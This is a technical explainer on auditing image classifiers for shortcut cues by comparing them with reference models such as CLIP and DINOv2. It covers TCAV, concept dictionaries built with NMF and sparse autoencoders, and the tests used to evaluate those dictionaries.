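# Concept-based auditing of image classifiers by comparison with reference models

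## Shortcuts, concepts and reference models

Concept-based auditing is a way of finding out which visual properties an image classifier uses to assign labels, and whether they are the right ones. A concept is a visual property that a person can recognise, such as a texture, an object part or a background. In an audit by comparison, the auditor uses a second model (the reference model), rather than the classifier under examination (the audited classifier), to describe the images, and compares that description with the audited classifier's behaviour. The auditor is looking for shortcuts, which are cues that the classifier uses and that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means.

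### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

An image enters a neural network as a long list of pixel values. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the numbers at a given layer are the image's activations there. The final layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the score for class $k$. The predicted label is then

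$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

Training adjusts the network until its average error on labelled examples is small, but it doesn't constrain how the network gets the labels right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives only images and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If the water behind the bird predicts the label and is easier to learn than the bird, the network tends to rely on the water.

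Ordinary testing does not detect this, because developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the top left or bottom right. At least three cues distinguish the two: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position. A small fully connected network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted the label.

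The same thing happens with photographs and medical scans. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

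A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data, whether or not any classifier uses it. It becomes a shortcut when a classifier bases its decisions on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces such links to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. Whether a link is spurious depends on the task. For someone classifying birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be the distraction.

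This fault is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer questions. Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. They compared a neural network with an older type of model built on Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". They then made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting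 the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

So a second model with similar accuracy helped to expose a fault that the test score had not revealed. But the second model, the neural network, also had a shortcut. It used the uniform blue padding at the edges of the image to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only later, by clustering heatmaps across the dataset.

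### Waterbirds and CelebA

Research on shortcuts needs datasets where the cue is known in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) supplied the two most common ones in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. For CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the cue is gender.

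Each dataset has two labels and two values of the cue, which gives four groups. The groups that break the pattern are small. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, and CelebA has 1,387 blond men among 162,770. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. With $y$ for the label and $a$ for the cue,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(a,y)} \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid a, y\big).$$

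Sagawa and colleagues gave each class in the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of land and water backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. When they computed average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training set. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, under three settings, using the standard method of minimising average error. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

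| Training setting | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy changes by less than four points while worst-group accuracy falls from 60.0 to 6.7. The average is insensitive to such failures when the affected group is small. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so in a test set with the same proportions, a classifier could get 59% of them wrong and lose only half a point of average accuracy. Training accuracy didn't reveal the failure either. Under the standard setting, the network correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, and the failure appeared only on new images.

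Both datasets remain in use, but they make auditing easier than it usually is because the cue in every image is already labelled. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that such group labels are rarely available in practice, and that validation sets often hold too few images from the rare groups to guide the choice of a model. Four groups can also be too coarse. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most of the older training methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species inside the rare group changed. An auditor without group labels needs another way to sort images by their content, which concepts can provide.

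### Concepts as directions among the activations

Activations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed looking for concepts as directions in the space of activations instead. Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which later work usually dates to 2018.

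To find the direction that represents "striped" at some layer $l$ of the network, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, passes both through the network, and records the activations at that layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. How far an image's activations point along that vector serves as a concept activation, a measure of how strongly the model responds to the concept in that image. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by the angle between each picture's activations and the concept vector. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a "CEO" concept, pinstripes ranked highest.

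To ask whether the concept matters to a class, TCAV moves the activations a tiny step along the vector and measures the change in the class score:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l.$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images of class $k$ for which this quantity is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra images. The TCAV score does not measure the size of the increase. A random set of images also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and kept a concept only if its score differed reliably from 0.5.

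They also tested TCAV in a setting where the right answer was approximately known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was correct. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network depended on the caption. TCAV scores followed that measure closely for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps (heatmaps of important pixels) for the same kind of network picked the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment is small and its captions are an unusually clear-cut cue, but it shows that a concept score can give readers information they do not get from a heatmap.

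### Why the auditor looks outside the classifier

TCAV tests concepts that an analyst already suspects matter. To test "striped", for example, the analyst must first think of it and then find pictures of it. Nobody had noticed the source tag in PASCAL VOC, so an analyst probably would not have thought to test for it.

Algorithms, usually non-negative matrix factorisation or sparse autoencoders, can search the activations for recurring directions without such a list, but the vectors they find have no names. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) observe in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* that putting these concepts into words is not straightforward. Somebody has to look at the images that activate each vector most and guess what those images have in common.

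The work of building and naming concepts for one classifier does not carry over to the next, because each network has its own set of directions. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extracted concepts from pairs of networks and tested how well one network's activations predicted the other's concepts. In their leading example, both networks have a concept for sky background, but one network's concept for a bluejay's tail is poorly represented in the other. They also stress that two networks can reach the same accuracy with significantly different internal representations. An auditor with five candidate classifiers would therefore have to build and name five sets of concepts, and could not then match the concepts across classifiers.

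A reference model avoids much of this. The auditor names its concepts once and applies them to any classifier that can take the same images. However, the audited classifier may not have every concept found in the reference model, and it may use cues that the reference model lacks. Two models are often used as references because they are large, public and not trained for a particular classification task.

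*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training moves each image's vector close to the vector of its own text and away from those of other texts, so an auditor can measure how well any phrase fits any image without first collecting examples of the concept.

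In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a family of vision transformers on 142 million curated images without captions or labels. They trained one copy of the network to match another copy's output on different crops of an image and on hidden patches. The resulting features describe whole images and single patches in useful detail, but they aren't linked to words.

### Three roles for a reference model

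Studies that bring in a second model use it for different jobs, and an audit can fail differently depending on the job.

A reference model can be used to measure which concepts appear in a dataset. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts from CLIP's activations and uses them to describe a labelled dataset. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it finds a beach in about 75% of the pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" and an underwater scene in only 15%. The audited classifier is used only after this step, when the auditor sorts test images by concept and compares the classifier's accuracy across the groups. The auditor cannot sort images by a cue that the reference model does not detect.

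It can also be a space into which the auditor translates the classifier's features. Moayeri and colleagues fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $W^\top f_s(x) + b$, where $f_s(x)$ are the classifier's features for an image $x$, is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The auditor can then compare the translated features with CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "in a tree". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe in words the features behind a particular prediction. This approach depends on the translation, which could lose a distinction the classifier makes or add one it does not.

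The reference model can also be a counterpart, a model whose behaviour serves as the standard. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train a second classifier for the same label on data in which the label is about equally common for both values of a sensitive attribute, such as gender in CelebA. A third model predicts the attribute. They rank image regions by importance to each model and check whether the audited classifier's ranking resembles the attribute model's. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies the same three kinds of model to single images and then groups the resulting maps. Both methods compare regions rather than named concepts, so they can pick up cues that no person can see. But the auditor must already know the suspected attribute to balance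 the data, so this kind of counterpart can only test an existing suspicion.

In all three roles the auditor reasons in much the same way:

1. Take a set of images and record what the reference model registers in each: the strength of its concepts, a position in its space, or the regions that matter to its decision.
2. Record what the audited classifier does with the same images: its labels and errors, its translated features, or the regions that matter to it.
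3. Look for a property that goes with the classifier's behaviour more closely than the intended task would explain. On Waterbirds this could be accuracy on waterbirds that drops whenever the reference model registers forest instead of water.
4. Decide whether the property belongs to the meaning of the label. That is a judgement about the task, and the correlations from the previous step cannot make it.
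5. If the property does not belong, treat it as a candidate shortcut, then change it and see whether the output changes, because a concept can be readable from a model's activations (presence) without affecting its output (reliance).

Comparison with a reference model assumes that its errors and blind spots are at least partly independent of the audited classifier's. If both models treat open water as a sign of a seabird, they will agree on the images where the auditor needs them to differ.

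## How a concept dictionary is built

Before an auditor can describe images with a reference model's concepts, those concepts have to be extracted from the model's activations. The result is a concept dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the activations. Each vector is one entry, and ideally each entry stands for one thing a person would recognise. Building a dictionary takes five steps:

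1. Choose a model, a layer and a set of images.
2. Run the images through the model and record the activations at that layer, usually one vector per image patch.
3. Factorise the table of activations into a dictionary and a table of amounts, which gives how much of each entry each patch contains.
4. Look at the images or patches with the largest amount of each entry.
5. Name the entry.

### Model, layer and images

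Researchers developed most of these methods to explain a model through its own activations, but the procedure is the same when the model is a reference for auditing another model. Some methods fit one dictionary to several models at once, and others build a dictionary from patterns in the images instead of activations.

The choice of layer matters because a classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, and in doing so it blends concepts that belong to the same class. If a concept looks muddled, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes the 10% of image pieces where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into parts.

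They also choose images by the model's prediction rather than the true label, because leaving out misclassified images would hide some of what the model does. In their opening example, an ImageNet-trained network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts are dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

An auditor who wants a general vocabulary uses a much broader set of images. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran all 1.28 million ImageNet training images through DINOv2. The model divides each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, which gives 196 vectors per image and about 250 million in total. CRAFT instead cuts random crops from the images, enlarges them to full size and, for convolutional networks, averages each crop's activations over all positions. Either way, the table describes pieces of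 images, so the auditor can later see which part of a picture a dictionary entry responds to.

### Factorising with NMF

Suppose the table $A$ has $n$ rows, one per image piece, and $p$ columns, one per activation. If no activation is negative, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller non-negative tables whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 .$$

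The double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the objective is half the total squared error. $W$ has $r$ rows, each of them a concept vector, and $r$ is far smaller than $n$ or $p$. $U$ holds the amounts. Row $i$ of the table is then approximately

$$A_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} U_{ij}\, W_j .$$

Because neither the concepts nor their amounts can be negative, concepts can only be added together. For example, a patch can be some grass plus some horse, but not horse minus grass. This tends to produce parts that people can interpret. For a new image, the auditor keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that fit best.

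Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used this approach before CRAFT, which is the usual reference for it. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, they compared several factorisation methods and found that NMF approximated the network best and produced the concepts that made the most sense to people. CRAFT added the crops, the return to earlier layers, and a way to estimate how much each concept influences the output.

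*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes clustering, NMF and sparse autoencoders as the same factorisation under different constraints. For example, in $k$-means clustering, each piece of an image must use exactly one dictionary entry.

When the dictionary comes from the audited classifier itself, the reconstruction error (the difference between the product and $A$) can also be used to bound how much the classifier's output changes when the product replaces $A$. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that if the rest of the network changes its output by at most $L$ times any change in the activations, this replacement changes the output by at most $L$ times the reconstruction error. The output change and the error are both measured as root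 mean squares over the images. If the dictionary comes from a reference model, the guarantee covers that model's outputs, not the audited classifier's.

### Factorising with a sparse autoencoder

NMF has two practical drawbacks. It needs non-negative activations, which many modern networks don't produce, and the usual algorithms are not designed to work through the data in small batches. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation vector $a$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{a}$. In the TopK version, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it,

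$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative number to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, and $z$ gives the amount of each entry. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to reduce the squared error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2$.

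With four dictionary entries and $k = 2$, the encoder might produce the pre-activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2 for a patch. TopK keeps the two largest, 0.9 and 0.6, and sets the others to 0. The decoder then adds 0.9 times the first entry, 0.6 times the third and the fixed offset.

An older version has no TopK step and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

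The last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the amounts. For the same patch, the code would be 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the penalty would be $1.6\lambda$. The second entry stays active only if it reduces the squared error by enough to offset the $0.1\lambda$ it adds to the penalty.

The dictionary can be much larger than the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,576 entries, 32 times the number of activations per patch. The reason, Peng and colleagues explain, is that a large collection of images covers many concepts, while any single image contains few of them.

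They also argue that SAEs are better for finding unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. On 113 text classification tasks, a classifier trained on SAE codes did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations. If the same is true of images, an auditor who already suspects a particular cue is probably better off training a detector for it and using the SAE to look for cues nobody has thought of.

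### What the settings decide

If the dictionary is too small, concepts that tend to occur together end up in one entry. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this with artificial data containing two features. The second feature appears only when the first is present, and in 20% of those cases. When an SAE has a single entry, that entry represents the first feature plus some of the second, because the mixture gives a lower squared error than the first feature alone, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this.

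A larger dictionary introduces a different fault, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates with four artificial features and four entries. When the features occur independently, the SAE finds all four. When one feature occurs only together with a more general one, the entry for the specific feature also represents the general one, and the entry for the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is present. The SAE still reconstructs the input perfectly, using one active entry instead of two.

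In an audit, a "forest" entry could fail to activate on images of bamboo forest because a "bamboo" entry activates instead. An auditor who used the "forest" entry to collect all the birds photographed in forests would then miss those in bamboo forests. Both demonstrations use toy data, so they show that these faults can happen but not how common they are in vision models.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of SAE can only isolate concepts with a certain arrangement in activation space. An entry in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK entries compete with one another, which allows more flexible boundaries, but the concepts must differ in direction. Since TopK allows the same number of active entries for every input, it works poorly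 when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

They tested this on artificial clusters of points. The best ReLU entry perfectly identified a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 1, but the score never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively, and a TopK SAE reconstructed a cluster well only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

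Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose entries respond to an activation's distance from a stored point. It scored 1 on both the easy and the hard cluster, and its entries matched single classes best on DINOv2 activations from ten ImageNet classes. But they tested only mutually exclusive concepts, such as tench and French horn. A shortcut cue by definition appears together with the class, so these results give little evidence about whether SpaDE would separate the two.

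ReLU and TopK SAEs, unlike SpaDE, also share the assumption that a concept is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts these standard SAEs with other dictionary methods, which treat a concept as a set of landmark points. In a standard SAE, a property that varies continuously, such as the angle of a head, may therefore be spread over several entries that mean little individually.

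### Concepts that always occur together

Shortcuts can make it impossible to tell from reconstruction error whether two concepts need separate dictionary entries, whatever settings are used. Let $b$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "waterbird" and "water", and suppose the two concepts always occur together in equal amounts, so that every relevant activation has the form $a = \alpha(b + w)$. A dictionary with separate entries for $b$ and $w$ reconstructs $a$ with zero error, and so does a dictionary with the single entry $(b + w)/\sqrt{2}$.

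Sparsity favours the wrong dictionary, the one with the merged entry. The penalty is $2\lambda\alpha$ for the separate entries and about $1.41\lambda\alpha$ for the merged entry. Under TopK, the merged entry uses one of the $k$ places rather than two. A few exceptions to the pattern, such as the rare waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, would not change much, because fitting them badly adds little to the average error.

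Rocchi and colleagues stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that the loss cannot be used to determine which of them is meaningful. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that a method can recover the original components if they are statistically independent, but needs additional assumptions about how they produce the data if they depend on one another. A shortcut is a case of strong dependence, so an auditor cannot rely on the result for independent components.

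Recording activations per patch helps separate a cue from an object when the two are in different places. For example, a patch of open water contains no bird, even if every photograph shows both water and a bird. The separation isn't complete, because a vision transformer passes information between patches, so a water patch may carry traces of the bird. Recording per patch also can't separate properties that share the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a wing. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of SAE entries that were active on almost the same images and regions but represented different properties. In one pair, one entry represented the presence of a pattern and the other represented its density.

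The choice of images probably matters more. ImageNet contains many images of water without seabirds, which should help separate the two concepts in a dictionary built on it. If the auditor uses only images that the classifier labels "waterbird", as CRAFT's selection rule would suggest, those images provide the least evidence for separating them. This is a practical reason to take the vocabulary from a reference model and a broad collection of images.

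### Unstable dictionaries and archetypal SAEs

Since many dictionaries fit equally well, training the same SAE twice can produce two different ones. Fel and colleagues (2025) measured this by training each method four times with different random seeds, pairing the entries of the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. A value of 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Plain NMF can't handle DINOv2's negative activations, so they used two variants that can. The results for dictionaries with 2,000 entries were as follows.

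| Method | Variance reconstructed (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability near 0.5 means half the concepts disappear when the training is repeated. Because stability is an average, it would also be near 0.5 if every concept had shifted part of the way. An auditor should not rely on one run in either case.

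Their remedy, in the last row of the table, limits where the entries can lie. They first summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. Every entry is therefore close to an average of real activations and cannot drift off into directions that no image produces. Training adjusts only $W$ and $\Lambda$. This gives almost the same reconstruction as an ordinary TopK SAE, with the stability of NMF.

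Some of that stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zeros, so runs that share the same cluster centres begin with the same dictionary. Stable concepts may also be the wrong ones. If waterbird and water always occur together in equal amounts, every average of the activations contains both in equal amounts. The constraint then rules out separate entries for them, apart from whatever the small correction allows, and every run will return the merged entry.

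### Different training, different concepts

A dictionary can only contain what its model represents, and that depends on how the model was trained. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on the eleventh layer of two vision transformers, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2, using ImageNet images for both. In CLIP they found an entry that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest entry they could find for DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

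Another CLIP entry responded to crashes, whether the picture was a photograph of a wrecked car or a cartoon. In DINOv2, the same pictures activated several entries for narrower visual patterns such as crumpled metal. Stevens and colleagues think this difference comes from CLIP's training captions, which link pictures that have the same subject but look nothing alike.

The evidence for this contrast between CLIP and DINOv2 is a set of chosen examples rather than a count over the whole dictionary. The claim that DINOv2 has no entry for Brazil is the weaker half, because SAEs vary so much between runs that another run might have produced one. Still, the difference is plausible given how the two models were trained, and it affects what an audit can find. If a classifier relies on a cue defined by meaning rather than appearance, such as anything associated with a particular country, a CLIP dictionary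 may show it as one concept, while a DINOv2 dictionary may split it across many entries.

### Naming the entries

A dictionary of 24,576 entries is too large to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name the entries. Peng and colleagues describe the standard method for text. Researchers give the language model examples with a high amount of an entry and examples with a low amount, and it generates a name for what the high ones have in common. To test the name, they have a language model mark which of a set of examples fit it, then compare those marks with the entry's actual amounts in the examples.

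For images, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, does the same job. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave such a model the five images that most activated each entry. They either covered the patches where the entry was inactive or left the whole image visible under a heatmap.

They compared this with a method that needs no example images. They gave the model a blank white picture, added the entry's vector to the activations inside its image encoder, and asked it to describe the picture. For one entry, the method based on top images produced the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank-picture method produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

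Ferrando and colleagues call this error contextual bias. They examined the 300 entries on which the two methods' scores differed most. The top-image method with heatmaps gave a background entry an animal's name in 125 cases with each of the two vision-language models they tested. Covering the inactive patches reduced this to 23 cases for one model and 19 for the other. The rate across a whole dictionary is probably lower, since they picked these entries for their large score differences.

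Naming an entry for branches "bird" is about the worst mistake a naming method can make when an auditor is looking for shortcuts. The entry looks like a legitimate part of the label, so the auditor will pass over it.

Names from the blank-picture method did worse on most of the other measures, so the method is not a full replacement. One test generated new pictures from each name and compared how strongly they and random images activated the entry. For Gemma 3, one of the two models, the generated picture activated the entry more 68% of the time with names from the blank picture and 79% with names from top images and heatmaps. Using the top images and also adding the entry's vector raised this to 84%, but 116 of the 300 background entries still got an animal's name.

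*Sparse CLIP* (2026) changes the model instead of the naming method. It builds sparsity into CLIP's training so that the sparse features stay connected to text as well as images. Most SAEs for CLIP use only the image encoder and lose that connection.

Even a reasonable name leaves out a lot. Gu and colleagues gave a language model pairs of similar images and asked which one activated a given entry more, so guessing would be right half the time. On a dataset of North American birds, with entries from DINOv2, the model answered correctly in 62.8% of cases when given a written description of the entry and in 66.3% when given the entry's top images. Adding images with low activation raised its accuracy to 73.0%.

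Gu and colleagues then added evidence that doesn't depend on which images are in the collection. They turned an entry's amount up or down in a real image and used a decoder to convert the altered activations back into a picture, which shows what the entry changes. Adding these pictures raised accuracy to 74.8%, but on ImageNet, where the categories are broader, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. They also left out entries with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so their figures don't cover many of the entries that an auditor looking for shortcuts would most need to name correctly.

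## How a concept dictionary is tested

A dictionary entry with a sensible name can still cover only half of a concept, appear in only one training run, or perform no better than a random direction. Researchers have separate tests for these faults, and a dictionary that passes one test often fails another.

### Reconstruction

The usual first test measures how closely the dictionary reproduces the reference model's activations. The score is the share of variance explained,

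$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time. A low score shows that the dictionary has lost information, but a high score does not show that its entries are the right ones.

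*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial activations. Each activation combined about 20 directions from a pool of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 entries. In the more realistic of two settings, some directions were active far more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in that setting, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the uneven frequencies caused its lower recovery in the more realistic setting.

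A dictionary with a very high $R^2$ may therefore have no entry for a cue that appears in a small share of the images. Real activations are unlikely to follow this recipe exactly, so the recovery rates may not hold for them.

A related kind of test compares outputs instead of activations. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) defines a faithfulness measure by two choices, a surrogate and a distance. Let $h$ be an image's activations at the final layer and $f(h)$ the class scores that the model computes from them. The explanation $E$ consists of concept vectors and the importance of each concept to each class. The surrogate $s$ computes class scores from the explanation alone, and the distance $d$ measures how far they are from the real ones:

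$$d\big(f(h),\, s(E)\big).$$

The surrogate could, for example, multiply the amount of each concept by its importance and add up the results. Faithfulness figures depend on both the surrogate and the distance, so two published figures are comparable only if they share both. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead measures faithfulness one concept at a time, by adding a little of the concept to the activations, or removing it entirely, and recording how much the output changes.

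When the dictionary comes from a reference model, an auditor can adapt the surrogate test by using that model's concepts to predict the audited classifier's scores. If the predictions are poor, the classifier may be using something the dictionary lacks. Good predictions don't show that the classifier relies on those concepts. For example, when birds and water occur together, either one predicts the score, even if the classifier uses only the other.

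### Match with annotated concepts

A concept dictionary can be tested against labels that people have already given to the contents of images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 on two labelled collections. CUB contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird with 312 labelled attributes, such as belly pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labelled objects.

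For each entry, they recorded only whether it was active on an image. They then compared the entry's images with the attribute's images using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the entry's images that have the attribute, and $R$ is the share of the attribute's images on which the entry is active.

This score penalises concepts that are split across entries. Suppose 100 images have a striped belly, and two entries are each active on a different 50 of them. Each entry has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, so its F1 is 0.67, although together they identify the attribute perfectly. Klotz and colleagues therefore also matched attributes with groups of up to three entries. They picked the best-matching entry, set aside the images it covered, and then picked the entry that best matched the rest. They stopped early if another entry would not improve the group's F1. They also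 subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights, because larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance.

Groups of entries matched the attributes better than single entries did for all four types of SAE on both collections. But even the groups did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the reference model's activations for each attribute, so the activations contain information about the attributes that the dictionary doesn't capture.

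A high match score can also come from a confounded entry. An entry for reeds could match "webbed feet" if most web-footed birds in the collection stand among reeds. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird while preserving its pose and background, or to remove one object from a scene. The group matched to an attribute should switch on when the attribute is added and off when it is removed. On CUB, the match score of TopK SAEs rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 entries, but their score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, most types of SAE also matched the labels better at the largest sizes but did worse on the edited images.

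Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and running both tests together. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 entries, so their results do not directly cover dictionaries like those of Stevens and colleagues, which are six times that size. The tests also cover only labelled concepts. For example, CUB's attributes describe parts of birds, so a dictionary could pass without a usable entry for water.

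The choice of labelled images also affects the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two collections with labelled concepts, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). One of their methods was a surrogate, a regression that predicts the classifier's label from the concepts people had marked in the image. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

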